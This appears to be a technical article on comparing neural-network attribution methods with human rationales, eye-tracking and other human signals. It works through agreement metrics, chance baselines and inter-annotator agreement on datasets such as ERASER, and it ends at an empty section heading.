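# Comparing model explanations with human rationales, gaze and physiological signals

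## What is compared, and why

A neural network that classifies text or images gives an answer without explaining it. Attribution methods try to provide part of the explanation by scoring how much each part of the input, such as a word, pixel or region, contributed to the model's output. The correct scores are unknown, so researchers often compare the scores with human data. They ask people to mark the evidence for an answer, or record their gaze, brain activity or bodily reactions during the same task, and then measure how well the scores match this data.

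*Evaluating Webcam-based Gaze Data as an Alternative for Human Rationale Annotations* (Brandl, Eberle and colleagues, 2024) compares human rationales, gaze and model explanations on a reading task in which each short passage contains the answer to a question. For the question "Which department houses the works on paper of the costume collection?", crowdworkers marked the answer in the passage. Webcams recorded how long other people's eyes rested on each word while they looked for the answer. An attribution method scored each word's contribution for mBERT, a multilingual language model trained to pick out answers. The crowdworkers' marking covers the whole answer evenly, while the gaze times and attribution scores are both higher for the first part of the answer than for the second.

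In *Do humans and Convolutional Neural Networks attend to similar areas* (Müller, Dürschmidt and colleagues, 2023), 25 people sorted photographs into six categories, including lighthouses, while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. In a later round, they outlined the region they thought decisive. The outlines differed from the gaze maps even for the same picture. People outlined the lighthouse tower closely, but they looked mostly at its upper part and also at boats. The heatmap (an attribution drawn over the image) of a neural network tended to highlight the lower part of the tower, and for a lighthouse in a town it highlighted a car.

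### Families of attribution

Nearly all current language models are transformers. In a transformer, each token (a word or piece of a word) has a vector, a list of numbers that each layer updates by mixing in the vectors of other tokens. Attention weights are the proportions in that mix. The model computes them on every run, so they are the easiest explanation to show. But above the first layers, each vector already blends information from many tokens, so a high weight on the fifth position no longer means a high weight on the fifth token.

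In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) compared attention weights with the effect of blanking out each word. They used a small six-layer transformer that predicted whether the next verb should be singular or plural after openings such as "the key to the cabinets". They blanked out each word in turn and measured how much the probability of the right answer changed. The rank correlation between the attention weights and these changes (1 means the same order, 0 no relation) was 0.69 in the first layer, −0.11 in the third and 0.29 in the last.

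Their two remedies trace attention back to the input words. Attention rollout first averages each layer's attention heads, which are parallel sets of weights. It then gives half the weight to each position's own vector, because a transformer layer adds its input to its output: A = ½W + ½I, where W is the attention matrix and I the identity matrix. Finally, it multiplies these matrices from the bottom layer to the top. Each word's score is the product of the weights along each path, summed over all paths to that word. Attention flow uses the same graph but treats the weights as pipe capacities and computes the largest possible flow between the output and each word. A two-step path with weights 0.6 and 0.5 adds 0.3 to rollout but can carry up to 0.5 in attention flow. At the top layer of the small model, both methods reached a correlation of about 0.7 with the blanking scores. The gain did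 not extend to a pretrained sentiment classifier, where Abnar and Zuidema found correlations with gradients of at most 0.14 for raw attention, rollout and flow.

Rollout has two further limits. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out that it gives the same map whichever class the model favours. Rollout also follows only what attention passes along. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) states that this only approximates how the model's hidden states evolve.

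Gradient methods compute the rate at which the output would change if an input number changed slightly. Gradient times input multiplies that rate by the number itself, and summing these products over all the numbers in a word's vector gives the word's score. This score is the word's exact contribution in a purely linear model but only a local approximation in a deep network, and naive gradients are unstable in transformers.

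Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the method behind the scores in the costume example, passes the output score back through the model one layer at a time. Each unit divides the relevance it receives among the units that fed it, according to how much each contributed, so the total stays the same down to the input. Brandl and colleagues used a version for transformers that treats parts of the attention and normalisation steps as constants during the backward pass. This changes the attribution but not the model's predictions.

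LIME and SHAP need no access to the inside of the model. LIME alters or deletes parts of an input many times, collects the model's outputs, and fits a simple model to them, usually a weighted sum whose weights serve as the attribution. SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory. A part's score is the change in output when it is added to the parts already present, averaged over every order in which the parts could be added. Suppose a sentiment model gives "not bad" a score of +0.4, "bad" alone −0.8, and "not" alone, like an empty text, 0. "Not" adds 0 if it comes first and 1.2 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.6. The same calculation for "bad" gives −0.2, and the two values add up to the model's +0.4. The number of combinations doubles with every added word, so in practice SHAP samples or approximates. Even so, *AtMan* (2023), which introduced a perturbation method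 that takes less computation, estimated that LIME and SHAP need several hundred thousand runs of the model, too many for large language models.

Comparisons on images most often use Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues introduced in *Grad-CAM* (2016). It applies to convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters. The last convolutional layer produces a stack of coarse grids, or feature maps, each with high values where some visual pattern occurs. Grad-CAM weights each grid by the gradient of one class's score with respect to that grid, averaged over all positions. To produce the heatmap, it sums the weighted grids and sets negative values in the result to zero: L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAₖ), where Aₖ is a grid and αₖ its weight. Unlike rollout, Grad-CAM is specific to a class, so a photograph of a cat and a dog yields one heatmap for "cat" and another for "dog". Its heatmaps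 are blurry. In the lighthouse study, the grids had 14 by 14 cells and the photographs 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, so each cell covered a square about 73 pixels wide, which is too coarse to follow the outline of a tower as a drawing does.

### What people report and what instruments record

The simplest human signal is a rationale, which consists of the words an annotator highlights, or the part of an image they outline, to justify a label. What annotators mark depends heavily on the instructions. Some projects ask only for enough evidence to justify the label, while others ask for all of it, which is called exhaustive marking. In *What Human Rationales Tell Us about Machine Explanations*, Sen, Samory and colleagues object that the field has no standard template for requesting rationales, and that small changes in wording can change how people respond.

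Clicking and deblurring tasks infer which parts of an image are relevant from the parts people choose to uncover. In click-based tasks, each click uncovers a patch of a hidden or blurred image. Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016), in *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, showed online workers a blurred photograph with a question about it and had them sharpen the useful regions by rubbing them with the mouse. Repeated strokes sharpened a spot further, so even one person could produce a graded human attention map (a map of where people looked, clicked or uncovered an image during a task).

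Das and colleagues found that the maps changed with what workers knew when they made them. They tried three versions and had other people answer the questions from the partly sharpened pictures. Accuracy was 75.2 per cent with maps from workers who had not known the answer and 78.7 per cent when the workers had known it, close to the 80.0 per cent that people reached with the full photograph. It fell to 71.2 per cent when the workers had also seen the sharp original, perhaps because they then had to imagine the view of someone who had not seen it.

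Gaze can be recorded without asking people for a rationale. The eyes move in jumps, and each rest between jumps is called a fixation. In a reading study, software assigns every fixation to a word, and the total duration of all fixations on a word, including returns to it, is its total reading time. Brandl and colleagues divided this by the reader's total for the passage and averaged over readers, so that slow readers did not count for more than quick ones. For images, Müller, Dürschmidt and colleagues placed a soft-edged disc of weight around each fixation, scaled it by the fixation's duration, and added up the discs of all participants. They used a laboratory eye tracker. Webcams are cheaper but much less accurate. In a control test by Brandl and colleagues with ten people, one laptop and constant lighting, the tracking software's accuracy ranged from 11 to 70 per cent. It averaged 20 per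 cent for the four people who wore glasses and 54 per cent for the other six.

Brain and body recordings are less directly linked to the input than rationales or gaze. Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages at the scalp within milliseconds, functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen in the brain over seconds, and other sensors record heart rate, skin conductance or pupil width. None of these signals identifies a word or region by itself. Researchers must match each signal to what was on the screen at the time, allowing for the delay, before they can compare it with an attribution.

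Reports and recordings are both imperfect evidence of what a person used to make a judgement. People often do not know what they relied on. When asked to mark what makes a picture of a desert a desert, some outline all the sand and others outline an arbitrary patch. Faces and the centre of a picture attract gaze whether or not they matter. Gaze recordings also include places where the person expected something and found nothing, and they miss whatever the person took in at a glance.

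Müller, Dürschmidt and colleagues therefore arrange the tasks on a scale of intentionality, from spontaneous gaze, through deliberately looking at what is relevant, to drawing. In their photographs of lighthouses and windmills, the choice of task hardly affected how much of the image people selected. The areas that anyone drew covered 14 per cent of the image on average, and the areas that anyone looked at spontaneously covered 11 per cent. In pictures of offices and dining rooms, the figures were 74 and 18 per cent. People's intentions can also differ between gaze recordings. *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models* (2023) used gaze from people who were classifying a picture and from people who were explaining it as if to a young child.

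### Plausibility and faithfulness

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) criticized many papers for conflating two qualities of an attribution, plausibility and faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's output. Comparisons with human data measure plausibility as agreement with what people consider relevant, which is somewhat narrower than being convincing. Faithfulness has to be tested on the model itself, commonly by removing the highlighted parts to see whether the model's confidence drops (comprehensiveness), or by keeping only those parts to see whether the prediction holds (sufficiency).

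Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system whose explanations can be plausible without being faithful to the model's reasoning. It draws a heatmap over a text, highlighting random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the highlighted content words more convincing, so they accept right answers more often than wrong ones and do better at their task. The heatmap is useful, and it looks sensible when the model is right, but by design it does not reflect how the model reached any answer. In their other example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's real grounds. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in such a case.

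### From training aid to yardstick

Zaidan and colleagues introduced annotator rationales in 2007 to improve text classifiers, not to test explanations. According to *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), the method penalized a standard classifier during training whenever its parameters disagreed with what annotators had marked.

In visual question answering, a model answers a question about a picture. For the 2016 deblurring study, Das and colleagues collected human attention maps for nearly 60,000 pairs of question and image from about 800 workers. They offered the maps both for training models and for judging the attention maps that models produced on their own. The workers used a mouse because eye tracking on that scale would have been difficult and expensive. For text, ERASER brought together seven datasets with human rationales under common measures in 2019, because earlier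 studies had used different data and different scores, so their results could not be compared.

### Three uses

One use of these comparisons is to rank explanation methods for a fixed model by how closely they match human data. Brandl and colleagues ranked five methods (first-layer attention, last-layer attention, rollout, gradient times input, and LRP) by closeness to the marked answers and again by closeness to gaze, for four models in three languages. The two rankings correlated significantly in nine of the twelve combinations. Cheap webcam data might therefore substitute for marking where marking is not feasible, though Brandl and colleagues do not think it can fully replace good rationales yet. Ranking methods this way assumes that the model relies on roughly what people rely on. If it does not, a method that accurately showed what the model relies on would rank low.

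Someone checking whether a model uses sensible evidence assumes that the attribution is faithful and compares it with what people marked as relevant. Müller, Dürschmidt and colleagues cite a classifier of skin diseases whose heatmaps highlighted lips, fingers or hair instead of the diseased skin. Such a heatmap is implausible, but if it is faithful, it shows that the model relies on the wrong evidence. Human marks are not a suitable standard for every task. Sen and colleagues note that some systems are meant to find patterns that people have missed, and for those systems a low overlap with human marks is not a fault.

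The remaining use of these comparisons is to test whether models process an input as people do, which is as much a question for psychology as for engineering. Das and colleagues asked in their title whether humans and deep networks look at the same regions, and found that the models of 2016 did not seem to. Overlap is weaker evidence on this question than it may appear, because two maps could coincide and still record different things. A convolutional network processes every part of an image, so a dark area in its heatmap is one that contributed little to the decision, whereas an area where nobody's eyes rested is one that people saw only indistinctly, if at all.

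A poor match is even harder to interpret. In *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, Müller, Thoß and colleagues (2023) list three possible explanations: the network uses unsuitable parts of the image, the attribution method fails to show which parts the network used, or people are mistaken about which parts matter. A similarity score cannot distinguish between them. The researchers hid all but the most important 5 per cent of each picture, as chosen by gaze, by drawing or by one of two attribution methods, and had both people and the network classify what remained. People and the network largely agreed on which fragments were easy to classify when an attribution method had chosen them, but disagreed when the fragments came from human gaze or drawing.

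## How agreement is scored

Human marks are binary, whereas reading times and attribution scores are graded. Agreement measures differ in which of these forms they accept and in what they count as a mistake. The invented film review "The plot is thin but the acting is truly superb" illustrates these differences. It has ten tokens if each word counts as one, and a sentiment model classifies it as positive. Annotator A marks "truly superb" as the evidence for that label, and annotator B marks "acting is truly superb". An attribution method scores "superb" at 0.40, "thin" at 0.25, "acting" at 0.12, "truly" at 0.10, "plot" at 0.05 and "but" at 0.03. The other four tokens get 0.0125 each, so the scores add up to 1.

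### Overlap between sets of words

To compare scores with marks directly, researchers keep only the highest-scoring tokens. If they keep as many as the annotator marked, the comparison with A uses "superb" and "thin", and the comparison with B also includes "acting" and "truly".

Precision is the share of kept tokens that the annotator marked. Recall is the share of the annotator's tokens that were kept. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is close to the lower of the two when they differ widely. Against A, one of two tokens matches, so all three values are 0.50. Against B, three of four match, so all three are 0.75.

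Intersection over union (IoU) divides the number of tokens the two sets share by the number that appear in at least one of them. Against A, the sets share "superb" and together contain "superb", "thin" and "truly", which gives 1/3, or 0.33. Against B, the result is 3/5, or 0.60. For a single text, IoU contains the same information as F1, since IoU = F1 ÷ (2 − F1). For example, an F1 of 0.50 always corresponds to an IoU of 0.33.

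These overlaps treat the marks as sets of tokens, whereas ERASER compares spans, or unbroken runs of words. DeYoung and colleagues compute the IoU of each predicted span with each human span, count a match when the IoU exceeds 0.5, and calculate F1 from the matches. They considered exact matching too harsh because one extra token prevents a match but usually doesn't change the meaning.

In the review, "superb" is half of A's span "truly superb". Its IoU is exactly 0.5, which does not count as a match, so the span F1 is 0. If an IoU of 0.5 counted, the F1 would be 0.67. Against B, the predicted span "truly superb" is also half of the human span, so the F1 is 0, although the token sets overlap by 0.60. Span matching works poorly for attribution scores because the high scores are often scattered over a text. DeYoung and colleagues use span matching for models that select passages.

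Cohen's kappa (1960) corrects the agreement between two sets of marks for chance, using the formula κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ). Here pₒ is the observed share of tokens on which two people agree, and pₑ is the share expected if each had marked as many tokens as they actually did, but at random. A and B agree on eight of the ten tokens, two that both marked and six that neither did. Chance agreement is 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.56, so κ = 0.24 ÷ 0.44, or about 0.55. The correction matters most in long documents, where two people who each mark 1 per cent of the tokens at random will agree on about 98 per cent of them.

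Kappa is mostly used to compare annotators with one another, which gives the human ceiling for a model's score. It can also compare the model's top tokens with those an annotator marked, giving 0.38 for annotator A and 0.58 for annotator B. The model agrees with B slightly more than A does, but the comparison is unfair to A because the model's cut-off was based on the number of tokens B marked.

### Rankings compared with marks

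Two other measures need no cut-off, because they use the whole order of the scores. The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall as tokens are added one at a time, from the highest score down, and the area under this curve is called AUPRC. A common way to calculate it is average precision, which is the mean of the precision values at the ranks of the marked tokens. For A, "superb" is at rank 1, where precision is 1, and "truly" is at rank 4, where two of four tokens are correct, so the average is 0.75. Some software joins the points of the curve with straight lines instead, which gives 0.71 for the same ranking.

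ROC-AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen marked token has a higher score than a randomly chosen unmarked one, with ties counting as half. A's two marked tokens and the eight unmarked ones form 16 pairs. "Superb" scores higher than all eight unmarked tokens, and "truly" scores higher than all but "thin" and "acting". The marked token therefore has the higher score in 14 of the 16 pairs, which gives a ROC-AUC of 0.875.

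Against B, average precision is 0.70 if the four tied tokens enter the ranking together, and ROC-AUC is 0.73. Both are lower than for A, although F1 was higher for B. This is because B marked the word "is", which has one of the lowest scores. F1 counts it as one miss regardless of its rank, whereas average precision and ROC-AUC fall further the lower it ranks. Whether the model agrees better with A or B therefore depends on the measure.

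AUPRC and ROC-AUC can also differ sharply when marks are rare. Suppose ten of a document's 1,000 tokens are marked, and the explanation ranks them 51st to 60th. ROC-AUC is 0.95 because only 50 of the 990 unmarked tokens rank above the marked ones. Average precision is only 0.10 because those 50 tokens far outnumber the ten marked ones. For someone who reads only the highlighted words, the low value describes the explanation better.

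Both measures can compare graded values with binary marks, but the marks must be binary. Brandl and colleagues used ROC-AUC to test attributions against crowdworkers' marks and to test how well reading times alone pick out the marked answer.

### Graded signals on both sides

Reading times have no natural boundary between relevant and irrelevant words, and imposing one discards most of the information. Measures that compare two graded signals avoid this loss. Suppose readers of the review divide their reading time as follows (these numbers are also invented): "superb" 0.21, "acting" 0.17, "truly" 0.15, "thin" 0.14, "plot" 0.13, "but" 0.06, the later "is" 0.05, the earlier "is" 0.04, "The" 0.03 and "the" 0.02.

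Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation between the ranks of the values in two lists. If there are no ties, it equals 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a token's two ranks and n is the number of tokens. The model's scores and the reading times have a Spearman correlation of 0.93 because they rank the tokens in nearly the same order. The Pearson correlation between the values themselves is lower, at 0.82, because the model puts 40 per cent of its total score on "superb", while readers spent only 21 per cent of their reading time on it. Spearman correlation suits attributions whose units mean little, since any rescaling that keeps the order leaves it unchanged.

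Kullback-Leibler divergence treats both lists as probability distributions. It is Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ ÷ pᵢ), where qᵢ is the human share for token i and pᵢ is the model's share. Identical distributions give 0, larger values mean a worse match, and there is no upper limit. For the review, the divergence is 0.22, but swapping the two lists changes it to 0.20, so a study has to state which direction it used.

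The divergence is very sensitive to zeros. If the model had given the four lowest tokens 0 instead of 0.0125, the divergence would be infinite, because readers did look at those words. Researchers avoid this by adding a small constant, but the result then depends largely on the constant's size. For the review, a constant of 0.001 gives 0.52, while 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ gives 4.6. The MIT Saliency Benchmark, a public ranking of models that predict where people look in pictures, uses the smaller constant.

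Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2016), in *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?*, found the same effect in real data, using the fixations of 39 people on each of 300 photographs. One person's fixation map predicted where people looked with an average divergence of 6.19, far worse than the 2.09 of a map with the same value everywhere, because that person had not looked at many places where others did. An attribution that is zero for most of the input has the same problem.

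To rank explanation methods, Brandl and colleagues sorted the tokens by attribution, kept running totals of the model's scores and the human values in that order, and measured the area under the curve of human total against model total. An area of 0.5 means that the two signals are aligned, whereas in ROC-AUC it means chance. They read values near 0 as a sign that humans and model pick out different tokens. For the invented reading times, the model and the human data rank the words in almost the same order. The area is still 0.33, because the model's scores are more concentrated on a few words. The measure therefore depends on how concentrated the attribution scores are as well as on their order.

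### Choices that move a score

The F1 score depends on the cut-off, which is the number of tokens kept. Against A, keeping one, two, three or four tokens gives an F1 of 0.67, 0.50, 0.40 or 0.67. An experimenter who tried all four and reported the best would overstate the agreement. Using the annotator's own count is convenient, but it gives the model information it would not have on a new text. DeYoung and colleagues use the average length of the human rationales in each dataset when they turn scores into sets of tokens for their deletion tests. The average for A and B is three tokens, which gives an F1 of 0.40 against A and 0.57 against B.

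Other rules don't depend on the annotators. *Explanation Alignment*, by Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan, compared heatmaps with human-marked regions. It kept scores more than one standard deviation above the mean for gradient maps, and scores above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 for Grad-CAM. In the review, the first rule keeps only "superb" and "thin", and so does the second if the scores are scaled so that the highest is 1. F1 against B falls from 0.75 to 0.33 under either rule.

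**Subword merging.** Language models split many words into pieces, but people mark and read whole words, so the pieces' scores have to be combined. Suppose a tokenizer, the program that does the splitting, divides "superb" into "super" and "b", with scores of 0.22 and 0.18. Adding them gives 0.40, as before. Taking the mean gives 0.20 and taking the maximum gives 0.22, and either one moves "thin" into first place and lowers average precision against A from 0.75 to 0.50.

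Summing token scores to get a word's score suits attribution methods whose scores add up to the model's output, such as SHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation. But long and rare words have more tokens to sum, and people also look at these words longer. Part of a correlation with gaze can therefore come from the summing.

**Signed or absolute scores.** The example uses the absolute score for "thin", 0.25. Because "thin" is evidence against a positive label, a signed method would probably score it −0.25. This moves "thin" to the bottom of the ranking and raises average precision against A to 0.83 and ROC-AUC to 0.94. F1 stays at 0.50 because "acting" takes its place among the top-ranked words. Signed scores suit A's task, which was to mark evidence for the positive label, but absolute scores suit gaze better, since readers look at "thin" whichever label it supports.

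The same choice arises for images, where a gradient has a value for each colour channel of a pixel. In *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) used the largest absolute value across the channels and noted that the mean gave worse results.

**Averaging over people.** In the review, annotator B marked every token that A marked and some others, so the union of their rationales is B's set and the intersection is A's. The F1 is 0.75 against the union and 0.50 against the intersection. Scoring against each person separately and averaging gives 0.63. Gaze times averaged over many readers are less noisy than one reader's times, so a model usually correlates better with the average than with a typical individual. A human ceiling is comparable with the model's score only if the researchers calculate both in the same way.

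Another option is to keep the disagreement between annotators. Mohseni, Block and Ragan (2021), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations*, had ten people outline the informative parts of each picture and combined the outlines into a graded mask, brightest where the most outlines overlapped. They scored heatmaps by the mean absolute difference from this mask, pixel by pixel, which requires no cut-off. For 100 pictures of cats and dogs, these scores correlated at 0.90 with scores against a plain outline of the whole animal. However, the graded-mask scores matched other people's ratings of the heatmaps more closely, with a correlation of 0.43, compared with 0.27 for the plain outline.

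The mean absolute difference works poorly for small objects. If an animal fills 10 per cent of a picture, a completely empty heatmap differs from the plain outline by only 0.10 on average.

**Correlation per sentence or over pooled tokens.** The words' shares of reading time add up to 1 in every text, as do many attributions, so the average share is 0.20 in a five-word text and 0.05 in a twenty-word text. If researchers pool all 25 words before calculating a correlation, the words from the short text have higher values on average on both measures. The pooled correlation is then positive even if the two measures are unrelated within each text.

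Calculating a correlation for each text and averaging the results removes this effect, but short texts give erratic values. For ten words ranked at random, the Spearman correlation falls outside −0.65 to 0.65 about one time in twenty. A plain average also gives a five-word sentence as much weight as a forty-word one.

### Pointing, blurring and the centre of the image

The pointing game, which Zhang and colleagues introduced, tests only the highest point of a heatmap. If the highest point for a category, such as "dog", falls on a marked object of that category, it counts as a hit. Otherwise, it counts as a miss. The score is hits ÷ (hits + misses), averaged over categories. Zhang and colleagues allowed a margin of 15 pixels around each object to avoid penalizing coarse heatmaps too heavily, since some were only seven cells wide. In the review, the top token "superb" would be a hit for both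 annotators.

The pointing game suits binary regions and heatmaps that pick out one informative detail. Such heatmaps would get a low IoU score because they leave out the rest of the object. The pointing game is too easy when the regions are large. Bang and colleagues trained three smile classifiers with nearly equal accuracy and compared their heatmaps with outlines of parts of the face. One classifier's heatmaps had their highest point on the mouth in 84 per cent of pictures and another's in 0.2 per cent, but both classifiers scored above 99 per cent when the region was the skin of the whole face.

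IoU depends on the kind of heatmap. Bang and colleagues tested 195 image classifiers and found IoU scores between 0 and 0.2 with plain gradients. With Grad-CAM, which could be applied to 150 of the models, scores were between 0.1 and 0.6. Comparing two models is therefore meaningful only when both are scored with the same attribution method. When the method was the same, IoU and the pointing game ranked the models similarly, with a Spearman correlation of 0.90.

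Measures for gaze on images are either location-based or distribution-based, a division still used in *Evaluating Cross-Subject and Cross-Device Consistency in Visual Fixation Prediction* (2025). Location-based measures, such as ROC-AUC, use the heatmap's values at the exact points where people looked. Distribution-based measures, such as Pearson correlation and Kullback-Leibler divergence, compare the heatmap with a smooth map made from those points, as in the lighthouse study. The smoothing usually uses a Gaussian with a width of one degree of visual angle, which is about the size of the sharp centre of vision and also allows for eye-tracker error. In Bylinskii and colleagues' data, one degree was about 35 pixels.

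The width of the blur affects the scores. When Bylinskii and colleagues tested predictions with the right location but the wrong blur, the score that dropped most was similarity, which adds up the smaller of the two values at every pixel. Zhang and colleagues blurred the sparse, noisy attribution maps of three methods, and this slightly improved their scores in the pointing game. A comparison between a naturally smooth method such as Grad-CAM and a grainy one such as plain gradients may thus partly measure smoothness.

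Centre bias, the tendency of people to look at the middle of a picture, is a larger problem. On the photographs of Bylinskii and colleagues, predicting gaze with a blob in the centre of every picture gave a ROC-AUC of 0.78, almost as good as the 0.80 from using one person's actual fixations. Fixations from a different photograph still gave 0.68. *Learning a Saliency Evaluation Metric Using Crowdsourced Perceptual Judgments* (2018) reports that some models' ROC-AUC improved markedly just from adding weight to the centre or cutting off the borders.

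Shuffled AUC corrects for this by comparing the fixated points with points where people looked in other pictures, which also cluster in the centre. The central blob then scores 0.51 and the single person 0.64. The correction also lowers the score of a heatmap that is rightly bright in the middle. Information gain measures how many bits per fixation a map adds to a central blob. It requires maps that are probability distributions, which few attributions are. Normalized scanpath saliency subtracts the map's mean, divides by its standard deviation and averages the result at the fixated points, so chance is 0. The central blob scores 0.92 and the single person 1.65.

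*Saliency Prediction in the Deep Learning Era* (2018) notes that these measures often rank the same models differently. A result that holds under only one measure is weak evidence that one method agrees with people more closely than another.

### Chance baselines

No agreement score means much until it is clear what a trivial method would obtain on the same data. For the review, random choices of two or four tokens and random orders of all ten give these averages:

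| Measure | Model against A | Chance against A | Model against B | Chance against B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| IoU over token sets | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| Average precision | 0.75 | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| ROC-AUC | 0.875 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Kappa | 0.38 | 0 | 0.58 | 0 |

Most of the rise in F1 from A to B is due to higher chance agreement, since four marked tokens are easier to hit than two. Selecting the whole sentence would give an F1 of 0.33 against A and 0.57 against B. Exhaustive marking therefore raises many agreement scores even when the model is unchanged. Only ROC-AUC and kappa have the same chance level whatever share of the text is marked.

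In ERASER, attention weights reached an AUPRC of 0.606 against the human marks on CoS-E, a set of multiple-choice questions that require common sense. That is only slightly above the 0.594 that random scores averaged over ten runs, and gradients and LIME were below random. Rescaled in the manner of kappa, so that chance is 0 and a perfect score is 1, the result for attention is (0.606 − 0.594) ÷ (1 − 0.594), or 0.03. On ERASER's movie reviews, attention had a lower AUPRC of 0.417, but random scores reached only 0.259, so the rescaled value is higher, at 0.21.

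In a long text, the AUPRC of random scores is close to the share of marked tokens. In most of the ERASER datasets this is roughly what DeYoung and colleagues found. The shares below come from the part of each dataset set aside for validation:

| Dataset | Average tokens per text | Marked tokens | AUPRC of random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference (clinical trial reports) | 4,761 | 1.4% | 0.014 |
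| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 3,583 | 7.1% | 0.074 |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 303 | 18.5% | 0.186 |
| FEVER (checking of claims) | 327 | 21.6% | 0.244 |
| e-SNLI (pairs of sentences) | 16 | 25.6% | 0.357 |
| CoS-E (common-sense questions) | 28 | 27.1% | 0.594 |

Short texts have a higher baseline because a single marked token ranked near the top by chance raises the score a lot. For a random order of n tokens, r of them marked, the expected average precision is (1/n) × [Hₙ + (n − Hₙ)(r − 1) ÷ (n − 1)], where Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. For 16 tokens with four marked, this is 0.37, close to the figure for e-SNLI. For 28 tokens with seven or eight marked, it is about 0.35, far below the 0.594 for CoS-E. DeYoung and colleagues do not explain the difference. Random scores should still be evaluated with the same code and data as the attributions, because a baseline estimated from the share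 of marked tokens would have made attention look far better than chance.

For images, random points are too weak a baseline because of centre bias. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a baseline that always points at the middle of the picture. It scored 69.5 per cent on PASCAL VOC07, where large objects are common, and 27.7 per cent on COCO, where scenes are more crowded. On VOC07, layer-wise relevance propagation scored 68.1 per cent with one of the networks, slightly less than pointing at the middle.

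Gaze on text needs stronger baselines too. People look longer at long or rare words and often skip short, common ones such as "the", whatever the task. Word length and frequency can thus predict reading times without any model of the text's meaning. In the review, the number of letters alone has a Spearman correlation of 0.85 with the invented reading times, not far below the model's 0.93. Much of the model's agreement might come from low scores for short function words. A partial correlation measures the agreement that remains when word length is held constant. Here it is 0.72, so the model's scores follow the reading times beyond what length explains. A study of real gaze data would also control for word frequency in this way.

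## How far people agree with one another

Two people who give the same answer often mark different words as evidence for it, and no attribution can fully match both. An attribution's F1 of 0.60 against one annotator is poor if other annotators reach 0.90, but good if they reach only 0.62. Comparisons with people therefore need a human ceiling, the score one person gets against other people on the same data.

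DeYoung and colleagues published such figures for the text rationales in six of the seven ERASER datasets:

| Dataset | Comparison | Texts | Kappa | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Three crowdworkers, each against their joint majority | 199 | 0.618 | 0.617 |
| CoS-E | ERASER team against existing rationales | 100 | 0.619 | 0.654 |
| Movie reviews | Two hired annotators, each against their joint majority | 96 | 0.712 | 0.799 |
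| MultiRC | ERASER team against existing rationales | 99 | 0.728 | 0.749 |
| e-SNLI | Three original annotators, each against their joint majority | 9,807 | 0.743 | 0.799 |
| FEVER | ERASER team against existing rationales | 24 | 0.854 | 0.871 |

Agreement is reported as substantial or better throughout, but the six figures are hard to compare. The highest, for FEVER, comes from only 24 texts. FEVER rationales also consist of whole sentences, so two people who pick the same sentence agree on all of its tokens. A FEVER text has about 12 sentences of 27 tokens each. In e-SNLI, the average marked span is 1.6 tokens long, and people can disagree over every word.

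The rules for marking can also produce agreement. e-SNLI is a dataset for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. In the "neither" cases, the rules allowed annotators to mark words only in the hypothesis. Suppose the premise has 14 words and the hypothesis seven, and two annotators each mark two words of the hypothesis at random. Over all 21 words, their kappa averages 0.21 instead of 0, because the rule makes both leave the premise unmarked.

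For FEVER, MultiRC and CoS-E, members of the ERASER team marked some of the texts themselves. People building a benchmark know its conventions well, so new crowdworkers might agree less with the existing rationales. The BoolQ crowdworkers received $1.50 per text and took 21 minutes on average, which comes to about $4.30 an hour. DeYoung and colleagues had expected the task to be quicker and did not intend to pay so little. Haste may be one reason for the low agreement.

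The seventh dataset, Evidence Inference, has no human ceiling because only one annotator read each of its clinical trial reports. The annotators were medical professionals, and each report cost an average of $13 to mark. DeYoung and colleagues expected high agreement because of the annotators' expertise, but did not measure it.

### Agreement with one's own vote

For BoolQ, the movie reviews and e-SNLI, each annotator is compared with a majority vote that includes their own vote, which inflates the agreement. With three annotators, a word enters the majority rationale if at least two mark it, so the majority agrees with an annotator who marked a word if just one other annotator also marked it.

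Suppose three people each mark a quarter of the words in a long text at random. Any two of them have a kappa of 0 and an F1 of 0.25 with each other. Their majority rationale, the words that at least two of them marked, contains 15.6 per cent of the text, and each person has marked 70 per cent of those words. Against this majority, each person has a kappa of 0.43 and an F1 of 0.54. Annotators of e-SNLI also mark about a quarter of the words, so its kappa of 0.743 shows less agreement than it would if random marking scored 0.

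The movie reviews show how much this can matter in real data. Only two people marked each review, and their average recall against the "majority" was 0.989. Such high recall suggests that the majority rationale consisted of the words both people had marked, since each of them would then have marked all of it. If so, precision is the share of one person's marks that the other also made, and it averaged 0.693. When the two people are compared directly, one person's share is the precision and the other's is the recall, and F1 cannot exceed their mean. The direct F1 would therefore be at most about 0.69, compared with 0.799 in the table.

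BoolQ and CoS-E have almost the same kappa in the table, but only the BoolQ figure includes the annotators' own votes, so direct agreement between two BoolQ crowdworkers was probably lower than 0.618.

### What annotators are told

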